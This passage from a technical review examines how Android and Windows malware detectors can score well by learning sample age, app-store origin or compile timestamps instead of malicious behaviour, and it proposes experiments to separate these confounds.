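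The recall figures make the cause clearer, because settings that take malware from the same years use the same malware apps. The dataset has exactly 3,000 malware apps per year, and each setting uses all of those from its years. Drebin missed 7.9% of the new malware when the goodware was also new, but only 1.2% when the goodware was old. It missed 3.9% of the old malware when the goodware was also old, but only 0.5% when the goodware was new. The same malware was easier to separate from the goodware because the goodware had changed.

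The matched scores are not realistic estimates of performance either. Cross-validation ignores dates, half the apps are malware, and Liu and colleagues did not match the app stores of the two classes. Tegegn and Rubin took both classes from the same years and from Google Play, and trained only on earlier apps. They obtained F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.94, depending on the detector and period. But the four three-year settings share the same flaws, so the differences between them are still informative.

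### Dated features change sides

For Drebin, a feature's contribution to an app's score is its weight if the app contains it and zero otherwise. Liu and colleagues summarised these contributions with two formulas. If a_ij is the contribution of feature j to the verdict on app i, and there are N test apps, then:

average importance of j = (1/N) Σ a_ij, over all test apps i

top-T share of j = (1/N) Σ [j is among the T largest contributions for app i], over all test apps i

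The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The average measures how strongly a feature affects the score, and the share measures how often it is one of the main reasons for a verdict. Liu and colleagues calculated both separately for malware and goodware. They used attention weights as the contributions for XMal and LIME weights for the classifiers of Fan and colleagues.

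For Drebin, a feature's average importance is its weight multiplied by the share of apps that contain it. For example, a call with a weight of 0.5 that occurs in 60% of malware and 20% of goodware contributes an average of 0.3 in malware and 0.1 in goodware. Both contributions push the score towards malware. In the table below, a positive number means that the feature supported the class named in the column, so the call would appear as 0.30 under malware and −0.10 under goodware.

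| Feature | Change in Android or its libraries | New malware, old goodware: malware | New malware, old goodware: goodware | Old malware, new goodware: malware | Old malware, new goodware: goodware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Mobile Ads activity | added (2013) | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | added (level 16) | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| FOREGROUND_SERVICE | added (level 28) | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
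| getDeviceId() | deprecated (level 26) | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| HttpPost, for sending data to a web server | deprecated (level 22) | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.36 |
| GET_TASKS | deprecated (level 21) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

All three added features supported whichever class was newer. The Mobile Ads activity strongly indicated goodware when the goodware was newer and malware when the malware was newer, although it displays advertisements in both cases. A detector that classified apps by their behaviour should not reverse how it treats the same activity.

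The calls getDeviceId() and HttpPost were also associated with the older class, but much less evenly. The average contribution of getDeviceId() was 0.44 in old malware and only 0.05 in old goodware. If the call revealed only an app's age, the two values should be similar. A plausible explanation is that the call is linked to both age and behaviour. Both links would count towards malware when the malware is old, but they would count towards opposite classes and mostly cancel out when the goodware is old. This evidence is only suggestive, because each weight also depends on the other features in the vector.

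In their introduction, Liu and colleagues give GET_TASKS as an example of a deprecated feature that may have nothing to do with malicious behaviour. Its average contribution was minor, never exceeding 0.08, and it did not become a sign of goodware when the goodware was old.

Single features could be hand-picked examples, so the totals matter more. Liu and colleagues looked at the features with the ten largest contributions for each app. They counted the apps with at least one added feature in that group, and the apps with at least one removed or deprecated feature. An app can have both, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%.

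| Drebin trained and tested on | Class | Added feature in top ten | Removed feature in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| New malware, old goodware | malware | 92.6% | 30.2% |
| New malware, old goodware | goodware | 9.7% | 43.1% |
| Old malware, new goodware | malware | 18.3% | 84.5% |
| Old malware, new goodware | goodware | 90.5% | 25.0% |

For added features, the gap between the classes is 83 percentage points when the malware is new and 72 points when the goodware is new, compared with at most 19 points when the dates match. The gap reverses direction when the dates are swapped, as expected if a classifier uses age as a shortcut.

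Part of this contrast is inevitable, however. An app from 2011 cannot contain a permission from 2018, and in Drebin a missing feature contributes nothing, so added features would be rare in the top ten of the older class whatever the detector had learned. But the presence of recent features does not seem enough to explain the 90% or more in the newer class. When both classes were new, only 14% of malware and 11% of goodware had an added feature in the top ten, although those apps must have contained many such features. This comparison assumes that Liu and colleagues used the same list of added features in every setting.

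The evidence on removed features is weaker. With new malware and old goodware, removed features were more common in the top ten of the goodware than of the malware (43% vs. 30%). But in the top twenty they were more common in the malware (69% vs. 49%), the opposite of what a simple age rule would produce.

XMal and the classifiers explained with LIME show the same weakness. With old malware and new goodware, their results were:

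| Detector | Accuracy | Added feature in top ten: malware | Added feature in top ten: goodware | Removed feature in top ten: malware | Removed feature in top ten: goodware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMal | 98.2% | 1.0% | 77.0% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| Neural network with LIME | 98.6% | 0.8% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| Random forest with LIME | 98.7% | 0.7% | 81.6% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
| SVM with LIME | 98.1% | 2.4% | 82.7% | 77.1% | 78.1% |

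Liu and colleagues conclude from these figures that malware is likely to include removed features and goodware is likely to include added ones. The figures support the claim about added features, but removed features appear about equally often in both classes, and slightly more often in goodware for the SVM. This is most likely because new apps still contain many deprecated calls. XMal's explanation method may also contribute, because its attention weights are always positive, so a high weight shows that a feature mattered but not which class it supported. A deprecated call could rank in the top ten for both classes yet count towards a different classification in each.

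### Exchanging the years reverses the verdicts

Attribution scores show which features a detector responds to, but not how much its accuracy depends on them. To measure that, Liu and colleagues took Drebin detectors trained on one mismatched combination and tested them on the opposite one. The two combinations share no apps, because each class comes from a different period in training than in testing.

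They report accuracy, precision and recall. The share of goodware that the detector wrongly flagged follows from these. With equal numbers of malware and goodware, precision is r / (r + f), where r is recall and f is the share of goodware flagged. Rearranging gives:

f = r × (1 − precision) / precision

The detector trained on old malware and new goodware had a recall (r) of 0.0487 and a precision of 0.0598, so its false positive rate (f) was 0.0487 × 0.9402 / 0.0598 = 0.766. The detector trained on new malware and old goodware had a recall of 0.0346 and a precision of 0.0395, so f = 0.841. These results match the reported accuracies of 14.1% and 9.7%, since accuracy is the average of r and 1 − f: (0.0487 + 0.234) / 2 = 0.141 and (0.0346 + 0.159) / 2 = 0.097.

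| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Malware caught | Goodware flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old malware, new goodware | New malware, old goodware | 14.2% | 4.9% | 76.6% |
| New malware, old goodware | Old malware, new goodware | 9.7% | 3.5% | 84.1% |

A detector that had learned nothing useful would flag both classes at the same rate, and its accuracy would be 50%. To score below 50%, it has to flag goodware more often than malware. Here the detectors flagged goodware about 16 times as often as malware in one direction and 24 times as often in the other. Reversing every verdict would have given accuracies of 86% and 90%. The detectors were still picking up a strong signal that separated the classes, but that signal now indicated the wrong class.

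Concept drift normally looks different, in that detectors lose much of their ability to recognise malware but do not start flagging most goodware. For example, a linear SVM that Haque and colleagues trained on goodware and malware from the same years missed 70% of the malware from 2018 to 2025 but flagged only 1.3% of the goodware. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be about 64%. *Moirae* (2026), which proposes a detector made of cooperating AI agents, similarly tests conventional detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. The accuracy of one, CL-Malware, fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021.

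The features behind the verdicts are also consistent with a reversed cue. Drebin trained on new malware and old goodware still treated added features as a sign of malware after the exchange. Of the apps it labelled malware, 88% had an added feature among the top ten behind the verdict, against 12% of those it labelled goodware. For the detector trained on old malware and new goodware, the shares were 8% and 80%. Liu and colleagues head these rows "malware" and "benign" without saying whether they mean the true class or the verdict. They must mean the verdict, because most of the old malware could not have contained features that Google added years later.

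However, the exchange also changes the malware families. Chow and colleagues found that in one dataset new families steadily replaced those of 2014 over the following four years, so malware from 2010 to 2012 probably shares few families with malware from 2018 to 2020. Drebin would therefore have missed much of the exchanged malware even if it had never used an app's age, just as the SVM of Haque and colleagues missed 70%. The recall of 3% to 5% is not, by itself, good evidence of a shortcut.

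The false alarms are better evidence, because a change in malware families does not affect the goodware. However, the detector trained on new goodware had no goodware from 2010 to 2012 in its training set, so it might have flagged such apps simply because they looked unusual. The natural control would be to train Drebin on new apps of both classes and test it on old apps of both classes, but Liu and colleagues do not report this.

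Pendlebury and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained Drebin on later apps and tested it on earlier ones, with 10% malware, and its F1 was 0.76. That score limits how many false positives there could have been. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. In 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, TP is at most 100, so an F1 of 0.76 allows at most 63 errors in total. Even if all 63 were false positives, Drebin would have flagged only 7% of the 900 goodware apps. The data covered just three years, and the rate could well be higher for goodware that is eight years older than the training apps. Still, testing on older apps does not in itself make Drebin flag most goodware, and a rate of 77% is hard to explain without a mismatch in the training data.

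App stores could also have affected the results, since Liu and colleagues did not choose apps by store. Chow and colleagues report that 95% of AndroZoo's goodware has appeared on Google Play, but only 30% of its malware has. If this difference was similar in both periods, a detector that recognised the store would have kept some of its accuracy after the exchange, so the difference would have reduced the fall in accuracy rather than caused it.

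Drebin also seems to have learned something besides age. If a detector relied only on age, its accuracy before and after the exchange would add up to about 100%, as in the calculation with three API calls. The actual sums are 113% and 109%. Most of the excess comes from old goodware, 23% of which the detector still classified correctly even though its age should have made it look like malware. Old malware differs from new goodware in behaviour as well as age, so a detector trained on them can learn both differences.

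Liu and colleagues report the exchange only for Drebin. XMal and the other classifiers would probably fail in the same way, but this is an inference from how rarely added features ranked among the top ten for malware and how often they did for goodware.

### Scores rise with the gap in years

If detectors separate malware from goodware by age, their task should get easier as the age gap grows. To test this, Liu and colleagues paired malware from 2010 with goodware from each year from 2010 to 2020 in turn. They repeated the experiment with malware-to-goodware ratios of 1:1, 4:1 and 1:4.

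F1 and accuracy tended to rise with the gap in years between goodware and malware for all three approaches, whatever the proportion of malware. The share of goodware with an added feature in Drebin's top ten also rose steadily. The malware was the same throughout, so better detection of malicious behaviour cannot explain the trend. The rise was gradual, so a gap of two or three years may also inflate scores, though by less than a gap of ten.

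F1 also varied with the proportion of malware, and was highest when malware outnumbered goodware and lowest when it was in the minority. This is largely because precision depends on the share of malware. For example, a detector that catches 95% of malware and flags 5% of goodware has an F1 of 0.97 if four fifths of the apps are malware, but 0.88 if one fifth are. Comparing studies with different proportions of malware can therefore hide or exaggerate the effect of taking goodware and malware from different years.

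The test with the widest gap also showed that the list of dated features is incomplete. Liu and colleagues took the dates of permissions and API calls from a file that records changes to Android up to API level 30. When they trained Drebin on malware from 2010 and goodware from 2020, only three of the ten most important features for recognising goodware were on their list of added features. The other seven also had high importance only when the goodware was recent, so they behaved like dated features even though they were not on the list. The shares of apps with a dated feature in the top ten therefore probably understate how much the detectors relied on age.

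Using few features does not by itself prevent the problem. XMal and the classifiers of Fan and colleagues were affected with only 154 features, which were enough for at least 98% accuracy when the malware was old and the goodware new. Liu and colleagues conclude that selecting or reducing features cannot eliminate the problem, but the experiment does not show this. Wu, Chen and colleagues chose the 154 features for their effectiveness in detecting malware, not for their stability over time, and the list still contains calls and permissions that Google added or deprecated.

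## Can a detector learn where a sample came from?

Goodware and malware often differ in origin as well as age. Most goodware in Android research comes from Google Play, while much of the malware comes from Chinese stores or VirusShare. A source artifact is a feature that reveals which store or repository a sample came from. A detector can use it as a shortcut, just as it can use an era feature. Two research groups demonstrated this on Android by changing where the malware came from. On Windows, the best evidence concerns goodware that researchers copied from Windows itself.

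### A web address as a sign of goodware

Arp and colleagues, who compiled the list of ten pitfalls, built two datasets with the same 10,000 goodware apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malware apps from the Chinese stores Anzhi and AppChina to one dataset and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. At least ten antivirus engines had flagged each malware app. The researchers trained a linear SVM on each dataset, once with Drebin's features and once with those of Opseqs, a detector that uses sequences of bytecode instructions.

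| | Drebin, malware from Chinese stores | Drebin, malware from Google Play | Opseqs, malware from Chinese stores | Opseqs, malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

When the malware and goodware both came from Google Play, recall was 11.8 percentage points lower for Drebin and 14.9 points lower for Opseqs. Drebin's accuracy hardly changed, because only one app in eleven was malware, but its errors roughly tripled. The reported figures imply that, per 1,000 malware and 10,000 goodware apps, it missed 154 malware apps instead of 36 and raised about 64 false alarms instead of 32.

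When the malware came from Chinese stores, the address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly indicated goodware. Drebin collects network addresses from an app's bytecode, and many apps on Google Play link to their own store page, for example to ask for a rating. Developers who write for Anzhi or AppChina have less reason to include this link because Google Play is not available in mainland China. The link is unrelated to harm, and malware from Google Play probably often contains it too, in which case it would not help distinguish that malware from goodware.

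The address cannot explain everything, because Opseqs does not use addresses and its recall fell further than Drebin's. Instruction sequences might also reveal an app's store, for example through advertising or payment libraries that are common in Chinese apps. Alternatively, malware on Google Play might be harder to recognise because it had to get past Google's checks. Arp and colleagues did not train a detector on one dataset and test it on the other, so their results do not separate these explanations. In their original article, they took the address as "indicating" that the classifier had learned to distinguish origins. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version, uses "suggesting" instead, which fits the evidence better.

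### Exchanging the stores

Chow and colleagues tested detectors across app stores. They took 15,000 goodware and 15,000 malware apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from AndroZoo's other markets combined, 60,000 apps in total. Each training set had 10,000 apps per class, and the test sets generally had 4,500 goodware and 500 malware apps. They compared sixteen pairs of training and test sets, sampled each configuration three times and averaged the results.

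Drebin was one of their five detectors. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features, and MalScan analyses which of an app's functions call which others. RAMDA is a neural network that focuses on permissions, intents and sensitive API calls. HCC uses the names of malware families during training to learn a representation that separates the classes better. Half of the sixteen pairs used a mixture of markets. The other half gave these F1 scores:

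| Training goodware / malware | Test goodware / malware | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan | RAMDA | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play / Play | Play / Play | 0.776 | 0.788 | 0.841 | 0.524 | 0.813 |
| Other / Other | Other / Other | 0.658 | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.514 | 0.782 |
| Play / Play | Other / Other | 0.265 | 0.247 | 0.298 | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Other / Other | Play / Play | 0.415 | 0.290 | 0.416 | 0.262 | 0.348 |
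| Play / Other | Play / Other | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.814 | 0.844 | 0.936 |
| Play / Other | Other / Play | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| Other / Play | Other / Play | 0.829 | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.626 | 0.910 |
| Other / Play | Play / Other | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.140 | 0.074 | 0.107 |

HCC had an F1 of 0.813 when all the apps came from Google Play. With goodware from Google Play and malware from other markets, its F1 was 0.936, but it fell to 0.076 on test data with those sources swapped. Taking the two classes from different markets usually raised the score, but MalScan did slightly worse with Google Play goodware and malware from elsewhere (0.814) than with Google Play alone (0.841).

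The pairs in which both classes move to a different market are a control. A detector trained only on Google Play apps cannot have learned to associate a market with malware, but HCC's F1 still fell to 0.261 on apps from other markets. Apps evidently differ a lot between markets, so much of the drop after the exchange would probably have occurred without the shortcut.

But the exchange lowered F1 more than the move alone. A detector that flagged every app in the test set would catch all 500 malware apps and raise 4,500 false alarms, for an F1 of 1,000 / 5,500, or 0.18. If a detector flags the same share q of both classes, its F1 is 2q / (10q + 1), which never exceeds 0.18. The detectors tested after a simple move between markets all scored above this limit (0.227 to 0.416), so they still flagged a larger share of malware than of goodware. After an exchange, all the scores were below it (0.061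 to 0.142).

A low F1 does not prove that the verdicts reversed, since a detector that rarely flags anything also has a low F1. Suppose HCC caught a share r of the malware and flagged a share f of the goodware. Then:

F1 = 2 × 500r / (500r + 4,500f + 500)

With an F1 of 0.076, this gives r ≈ 0.04 + 0.36f. HCC must therefore have flagged a larger share of the goodware than of the malware, unless it flagged less than about 6% of the goodware. Such a low rate is unlikely for a detector whose training malware all came from the same group of markets as the test goodware. Chow and colleagues do not report either rate, so this is an inference.

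Training on apps from several markets barely lowered HCC's F1 when the malware and benign apps had the same mixture of markets. When trained on equal numbers of apps from Google Play and other markets, HCC had an F1 of 0.799 on Google Play and 0.781 on the other markets, compared with 0.813 and 0.782 when trained on each group alone. DeepDrebin's F1 on the other markets fell further, from 0.699 when trained on those markets alone to 0.566 when trained on the mixture.

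The experiment has two weaknesses. The "other" group combines many sources, and AndroZoo's malware and goodware are spread unevenly among them. For example, VirusShare holds 16% of AndroZoo's malware but only 0.12% of its goodware. Unless Chow and colleagues balanced the sources within the group, a detector could have learned to tell those sources apart even in the supposedly matched setting. Chow and colleagues also had too few apps per period to test by date, so apps from Google Play and other markets may have differed in age.

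### How much could a store rule achieve?

The goodware and malware in APIGraph match in date but not in source. A simple calculation shows how much a detector could gain from this difference. Suppose a rule labels an app malware if it has never appeared on Google Play, and malware makes up 10% of the apps. From the shares that Chow and colleagues report, its F1 would be:

| Collection | Goodware on Google Play | Malware on Google Play | F1 of the store rule |
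|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 99.99% | 10.13% | 0.95 |
| AndroZoo | 94.91% | 29.50% | 0.65 |
| Transcendent | 95.33% | 49.29% | 0.53 |

For APIGraph, the rule catches 89.87 of every 100 malware apps and flags only 0.09 of every 900 goodware apps. A real detector takes an app's contents as input, not a list of its stores, so it could apply the rule only to the extent that the contents reveal the store. But on APIGraph, a detector that recognised Google Play apps perfectly and used no information about malicious behaviour would outperform most published detectors.

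HCC's actual scores differ between the datasets in the same way. When Chow and colleagues trained it on one year and tested it on the next, its average F1 was 0.91 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. The other four detectors also scored higher on APIGraph, by 0.16 to 0.20. False positive rates were steady on APIGraph and varied much more on Transcendent, as one would expect if APIGraph's goodware were easy to recognise by its origin.

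The two datasets also differ in their VirusTotal thresholds, which are 15 for APIGraph and 4 for Transcendent, so APIGraph's malware may be easier to detect. Chow and colleagues checked this by drawing new malware for APIGraph from similar sources with a threshold of 4. HCC's average F1 over the whole test period was 0.83 with the new malware and 0.84 with the original, so the threshold does not seem to explain much of the gap. Malware families also changed less predictably in APIGraph than in Transcendent, where new families steadily replaced old ones. The difference in sources is a plausible reason for the higher scores, but the comparison does not isolate its effect.

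### Windows goodware from Microsoft

Windows programs come as PE (Portable Executable) files, which begin with headers that describe how the file is organised and what it needs to run. Windows has no large, dated collection of both goodware and malware equivalent to AndroZoo. Repositories such as VirusShare supply plenty of malware, but researchers have often obtained goodware by copying the files of a fresh Windows installation, nearly all of which are published by Microsoft.

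Raff, Zak and colleagues reported in 2016 that detectors based on byte n-grams overfit severely when their benign training files come mostly from Microsoft. Byte n-grams are sequences of n consecutive bytes. For example, the bytes 4D 5A 90 contain two 2-grams, 4D5A and 5A90. Most of the useful information in the n-grams came from text in the files, and Microsoft's files typically contain its name, which makes the publisher easy to recognise. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) later described the detectors as learning to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign".

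Byte n-grams cover the whole file, so one might expect a detector with less information to avoid the problem. Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017), in *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, tested detectors that saw only fields from the first few hundred bytes. Their public collection contained malware from VirusShare and goodware that came almost entirely from Windows. A second collection came from an antivirus company, which had chosen malware and goodware to represent the files on customers' computers. They also tested on malware from another repository, Open Malware. Accuracy, with equal weight for each class, was as follows:

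| Trained on | Detector | Public collection | Company's files | Open Malware (malware only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection | Extra Trees | 99.1% | 69.9% | 99.9% |
| Public collection | Random forest | 99.5% | 71.5% | 95.5% |
| Company's files | Extra Trees | 86.4% | 80.7% | 85.5% |
| Company's files | Random forest | 78.9% | 82.3% | 64.4% |
| Company's files | Neural network | 90.8% | 83.7% | 89.9% |

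Extra Trees and random forests combine the votes of many decision trees. When trained on the public collection, they classified new files from the same sources almost perfectly but misclassified about 30% of the company's files. The detectors trained on the company's files did not have a similarly large drop in accuracy on the public collection.

The score of 99.9% on Open Malware does not show that Extra Trees had learned to recognise malware in general. Open Malware contains no goodware, so a detector that called every file malware unless it came from Microsoft would also score close to 100% there. It would score close to 100% on the public collection too, but only about 50% on the company's files, or somewhat more if some of the goodware came from Microsoft. The results for Extra Trees roughly fit this pattern. Accuracy on the company's goodware alone would have been a more direct test,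 but Raff and colleagues do not report it.

The company's files may have introduced biases of their own. For Extra Trees, the most important header field was a flag that marks a file as a library for other programs to use rather than a standalone program. Being a library doesn't indicate that a file is harmless, so the flag's importance may partly reflect which files the company collected. Raff, Barker and colleagues trained MalConv, their neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, only on the company's files. They considered its accuracy on the public collection the more interesting result because the company's training and test files may share a bias.

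PE-Miner, an influential earlier detector, may have had the same flaw. It was designed to detect more than 99% of malware with less than 1% false alarms. According to *EMBER* (2018), which introduced a public dataset of Windows files, PE-Miner's goodware consisted of 1,447 files from the operating system, and critics have suggested that the detector distinguished files that were part of Windows from files that were not. Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas also suspect overfitting, based on the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malware file higher than a randomly chosen goodware file. PE-Miner's reported AUC was 0.991, close to the 0.999 that they obtained on the public collection. When they trained detectors on the company's files, none had an AUC above 0.914 on those files. This is only indirect evidence, because PE-Miner used different features and data.

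### Compile timestamps on Windows

A PE header also contains a timestamp of when the file was compiled, so a detector could read a date directly instead of inferring it from features typical of an era. In *Machine learning for static analysis of malware*, the security company Fox-IT combined VirusShare malware with Windows files and made this timestamp a critical part of its investigation. But Windows does not require the timestamp to be correct.

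*Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) is the most detailed study of compile timestamps. It covers the 2.9 million Windows programs, half of them malware, in *EMBER2024* (2025), a dataset of more than 3.2 million files in six formats. Raff and Kapoor compared each program's compile timestamp with the date VirusTotal first received the file. The timestamp preceded that date by a median of 203.5 days for goodware and 3,157.3 days for malware.

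All the goodware and malware training files first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and September 2024, but the compile timestamps of the two classes are typically about eight years apart. The timestamp is one of the 2,568 features in EMBER2024's standard vector, so a detector can use this gap without inferring a file's age from anything else.

However, many of the timestamps are false, so the gap is not a reliable measure of age. Raff and Kapoor called a timestamp obviously bad if it met any of these conditions:

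- It was zero, earlier than 1995, or in 2030 or later.
- It was more than a day later than the file's arrival at VirusTotal.
- At least 1,000 files in the dataset had exactly the same timestamp, to the second.

In the training data, 24% of goodware and 45% of malware had an obviously bad timestamp. Attackers may falsify dates to hide when they built a program or to make it look like an old system file. For example, POSHSPY malware changed the dates on files it downloaded to before 2013, to exploit the assumption that old files are safe. Honest developers also produce wrong dates. Some replace the timestamp so that compiling the same code twice gives an identical file, and others compile on virtual machines whose clocks return to an old date each time.

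Using the timestamp is not always a shortcut. A deliberately falsified date is evidence of an attempt to deceive. Among malware with obviously bad timestamps, 86% had a timestamp shared by at least 1,000 files. Some of these shared timestamps may come from a tool that attackers used to produce many variants, and a detector that learned one would be recognising the tool rather than the period when the sample was made.

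Deleting the timestamp may not remove the information either. Raff and Kapoor trained a classifier to identify obviously bad timestamps without giving it the timestamp itself, and its AUC was 0.994. But one of its most influential features was the difference between the timestamp and the date of the file's digital signature, so the result does not show that the rest of the file reveals the timestamp. Another influential feature was the version of the linker (the tool that assembles the finished program), which can indicate age much as Android's build tools do.

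The features were poor predictors of when a file first appeared. Raff and Kapoor tried to order files by their arrival at VirusTotal with several kinds of model, and the best rank correlation with the true order was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. The test period was short, so the files arrived only weeks or months apart. Differences of several years could be much easier to detect, but a dataset that covers little more than a year cannot test this.

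Evidence of a date shortcut in Windows detectors is thin. Raff and Kapoor compared the malware scores of EMBER2024's original detectors with how much different groups of features contributed to their own classifier of bad timestamps. For all but one group, the correlations ranged from negative to positive, so there is no clear sign that the detectors had learned the same patterns as the classifier. The comparison does not measure how much the detectors relied on the timestamp, and Raff and Kapoor did not train a malware detector with and without it. Liu and colleagues swapped the years of goodware and malware on Android, but none of these Windows studies did.

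Some Windows studies test detectors on newer files. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020), byte n-grams remained effective on software up to three years newer than the training data. This is evidence about concept drift, but it doesn't show whether a detector exploits an age difference between the classes.

Unreliable dates can also weaken tests of drift. *EXE-Bench* (2026) trained detectors on files from 2017 and earlier, then sorted 125,921 newer ones into four-month periods by compile timestamp. In EMBER2024's test data, only 26% of timestamps were within 90 days of the file's arrival at VirusTotal. If the dates in *EXE-Bench* are similarly unreliable, many of its files may be in the wrong period.

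### Separating period from source

Age and source are easy to confuse, because changing where samples come from often changes their dates too. VirusShare malware and the files of a fresh Windows installation, for example, may differ in age as well as publisher. To measure the effect of one, researchers need to hold the other fixed. The main Android experiments and datasets compare as follows:

| Experiment or dataset | Years of the two classes | Sources of the two classes |
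|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | varied | not controlled |
| Arp and colleagues | not controlled | varied |
| Chow and colleagues, market experiment | not controlled | varied |
| APIGraph | matched | different |
| Tegegn and Rubin, Google Play data | matched | matched |

None of these changes one factor while keeping the other the same. APIGraph comes close, but isolating the effect of source would require a second dataset with malware from Google Play and the same years, labelling rules and class sizes.

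A complete design would use four training sets: one with years and sources matched, one with only the years different, one with only the sources different, and one with both different. If the score rises well above the matched setting when only the sources differ, age cannot explain the rise. The high score alone would not prove a shortcut, since malware from another store may be easier to detect. The detector therefore also needs a test with the sources exchanged.

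The same approach works for a detector that someone has already trained. Suppose its training malware was old and came from Chinese stores, while its training goodware was new and came from Google Play. Testing it on four groups of goodware shows which difference it relies on:

| Goodware tested | If the detector relies only on age | If the detector relies only on source |
|---|---|---|
| New, Google Play | accepts | accepts |
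| New, Chinese stores | accepts | flags |
| Old, Google Play | flags | accepts |
| Old, Chinese stores | flags | flags |

The two explanations predict different results only for the middle groups. A real detector will probably flag some apps in every group, so the rates need to be compared. If it flags 5% of new Google Play goodware, 40% of new goodware from Chinese stores and 20% of old Google Play goodware, then changing the source raises the rate by 35 percentage points and changing the age raises it by 15.

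Part of such an increase may occur because the apps are unfamiliar to the detector, as the results for detectors trained on a single market suggest. Researchers can estimate this part by training a second detector on new malware and goodware from Google Play and testing it on the same four groups. If that detector flags 15% of new goodware from Chinese stores and 5% from Google Play, unfamiliarity accounts for about 10 of the 35 percentage points.

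Some groups may be too small, because recent malware is scarce in AndroZoo and restricting it to a single store leaves even less. On Windows, fixing the period also requires choosing which date to use. Matching files by when they arrived at VirusTotal controls for when they were in circulation but not for when their developers built them, and the compile timestamp is too unreliable to use for the build date.

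## Do shortcuts remain when both classes share the same years and store?

Matching goodware and malware by year and store removes the two shortcuts described so far, but the classes can still differ in other ways unrelated to harm. To test how well a detector can perform by relying on such differences, Tegegn and Rubin built a deliberately naive classifier that uses only the names of the code packages inside an app. On matched data, its F1 was on average only about 0.05 below that of Drebin, the best of the six published detectors they tested.

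### How the study matched its apps

The main dataset contains 115,558 AndroZoo apps from 2011 to 2023, with equal numbers of goodware and malware for each year. All of them had appeared on Google Play. Tegegn and Rubin dated each app by when its developer compiled it, and kept only the latest version. They labelled the apps using new VirusTotal verdicts collected in January 2025, counting apps with at least five detections as malware and apps with none as goodware, and excluded the rest.

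In a second dataset, malware and goodware cover the same years but come from different sources. It contains 35,754 malware apps from VirusShare, dated 2012 to 2022, and an equal number of goodware apps from AndroZoo, matched year by year.

Of the 158 detectors in their literature survey, only 27 had public code. Two of these need to run the app, and 15 of the rest did not work without major repairs. From the remaining ten, Tegegn and Rubin chose six that use different kinds of features:

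| Detector | What it takes from an app |
|---|---|
| Drebin | permissions, components, calls and addresses |
| RevealDroid | counts of API calls and system calls |
| MamaDroid | which groups of API calls lead to which others |
| MalScan | the position of sensitive calls in the app's call graph |
| InterpretDL | the bytecode, drawn as a greyscale image |
| DetectBERT | the bytecode, processed by a language model |

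Each split covered four consecutive years, with the first two used for training and the last two for testing. Moving this window forward one year at a time gave ten splits for the Google Play dataset and eight for VirusShare. No detector was trained on apps newer than those it was tested on, so temporal leakage cannot explain the scores.

### A classifier that sees only package names

Android developers organise code into packages, which are named groups of classes; the class App.OrderBuzz.Cache, for example, belongs to the package App.OrderBuzz. The naive classifier, SIM, lists the packages in an app's bytecode and represents the app as a vector of ones and zeros, as Drebin does. It keeps the 1,000 package names that are most informative about whether an app is malware or benign and trains a linear SVM on them. Tegegn and Rubin also limited Drebin to its 1,000 most informative features,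 so the two classifiers differ mainly in what their features describe.

SIM performed about as well as the six detectors on most splits. It outperformed all of them when trained on Google Play apps from 2018 and 2019 and tested on apps from 2020 and 2021. The best of the six had an F1 of 0.936 on that split, which suggests that SIM's was at least as high.

The names were still informative up to two years after training, so SIM was not just memorising one batch of apps. Tegegn and Rubin call such cues "well-generalizing non-robust signals". These cues work on new apps, but a change as trivial as renaming a package can defeat them.

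SIM's success shows that a detector can score this well on matched data with no direct information about what an app does, so a high score on such data is weak evidence that a detector recognises malicious behaviour. It does not prove that the other detectors also rely on names, because two classifiers can reach similar scores in different ways. Drebin has access to some of the same information, since the name of a component usually includes the name of its package. MalScan has much less, because it looks only at a fixed list of sensitive calls.

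### Scores depend more on the period than on the detector

The six detectors' average scores varied greatly between the ten Google Play splits:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average F1 | Malware caught, first test year | Malware caught, second test year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 2013–2014 | 0.651 | 68.2% | 52.7% |
| 2012–2013 | 2014–2015 | 0.706 | 73.7% | 52.7% |
| 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 | 0.750 | 68.4% | 63.4% |
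| 2014–2015 | 2016–2017 | 0.655 | 74.9% | 31.1% |
| 2015–2016 | 2017–2018 | 0.855 | 83.5% | 78.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 2018–2019 | 0.883 | 87.3% | 80.1% |
| 2017–2018 | 2019–2020 | 0.875 | 88.4% | 77.3% |
| 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 | 0.790 | 78.4% | 63.1% |
| 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 | 0.935 | 94.4% | 86.8% |
| 2020–2021 | 2022–2023 | 0.919 | 85.7% | 87.8% |

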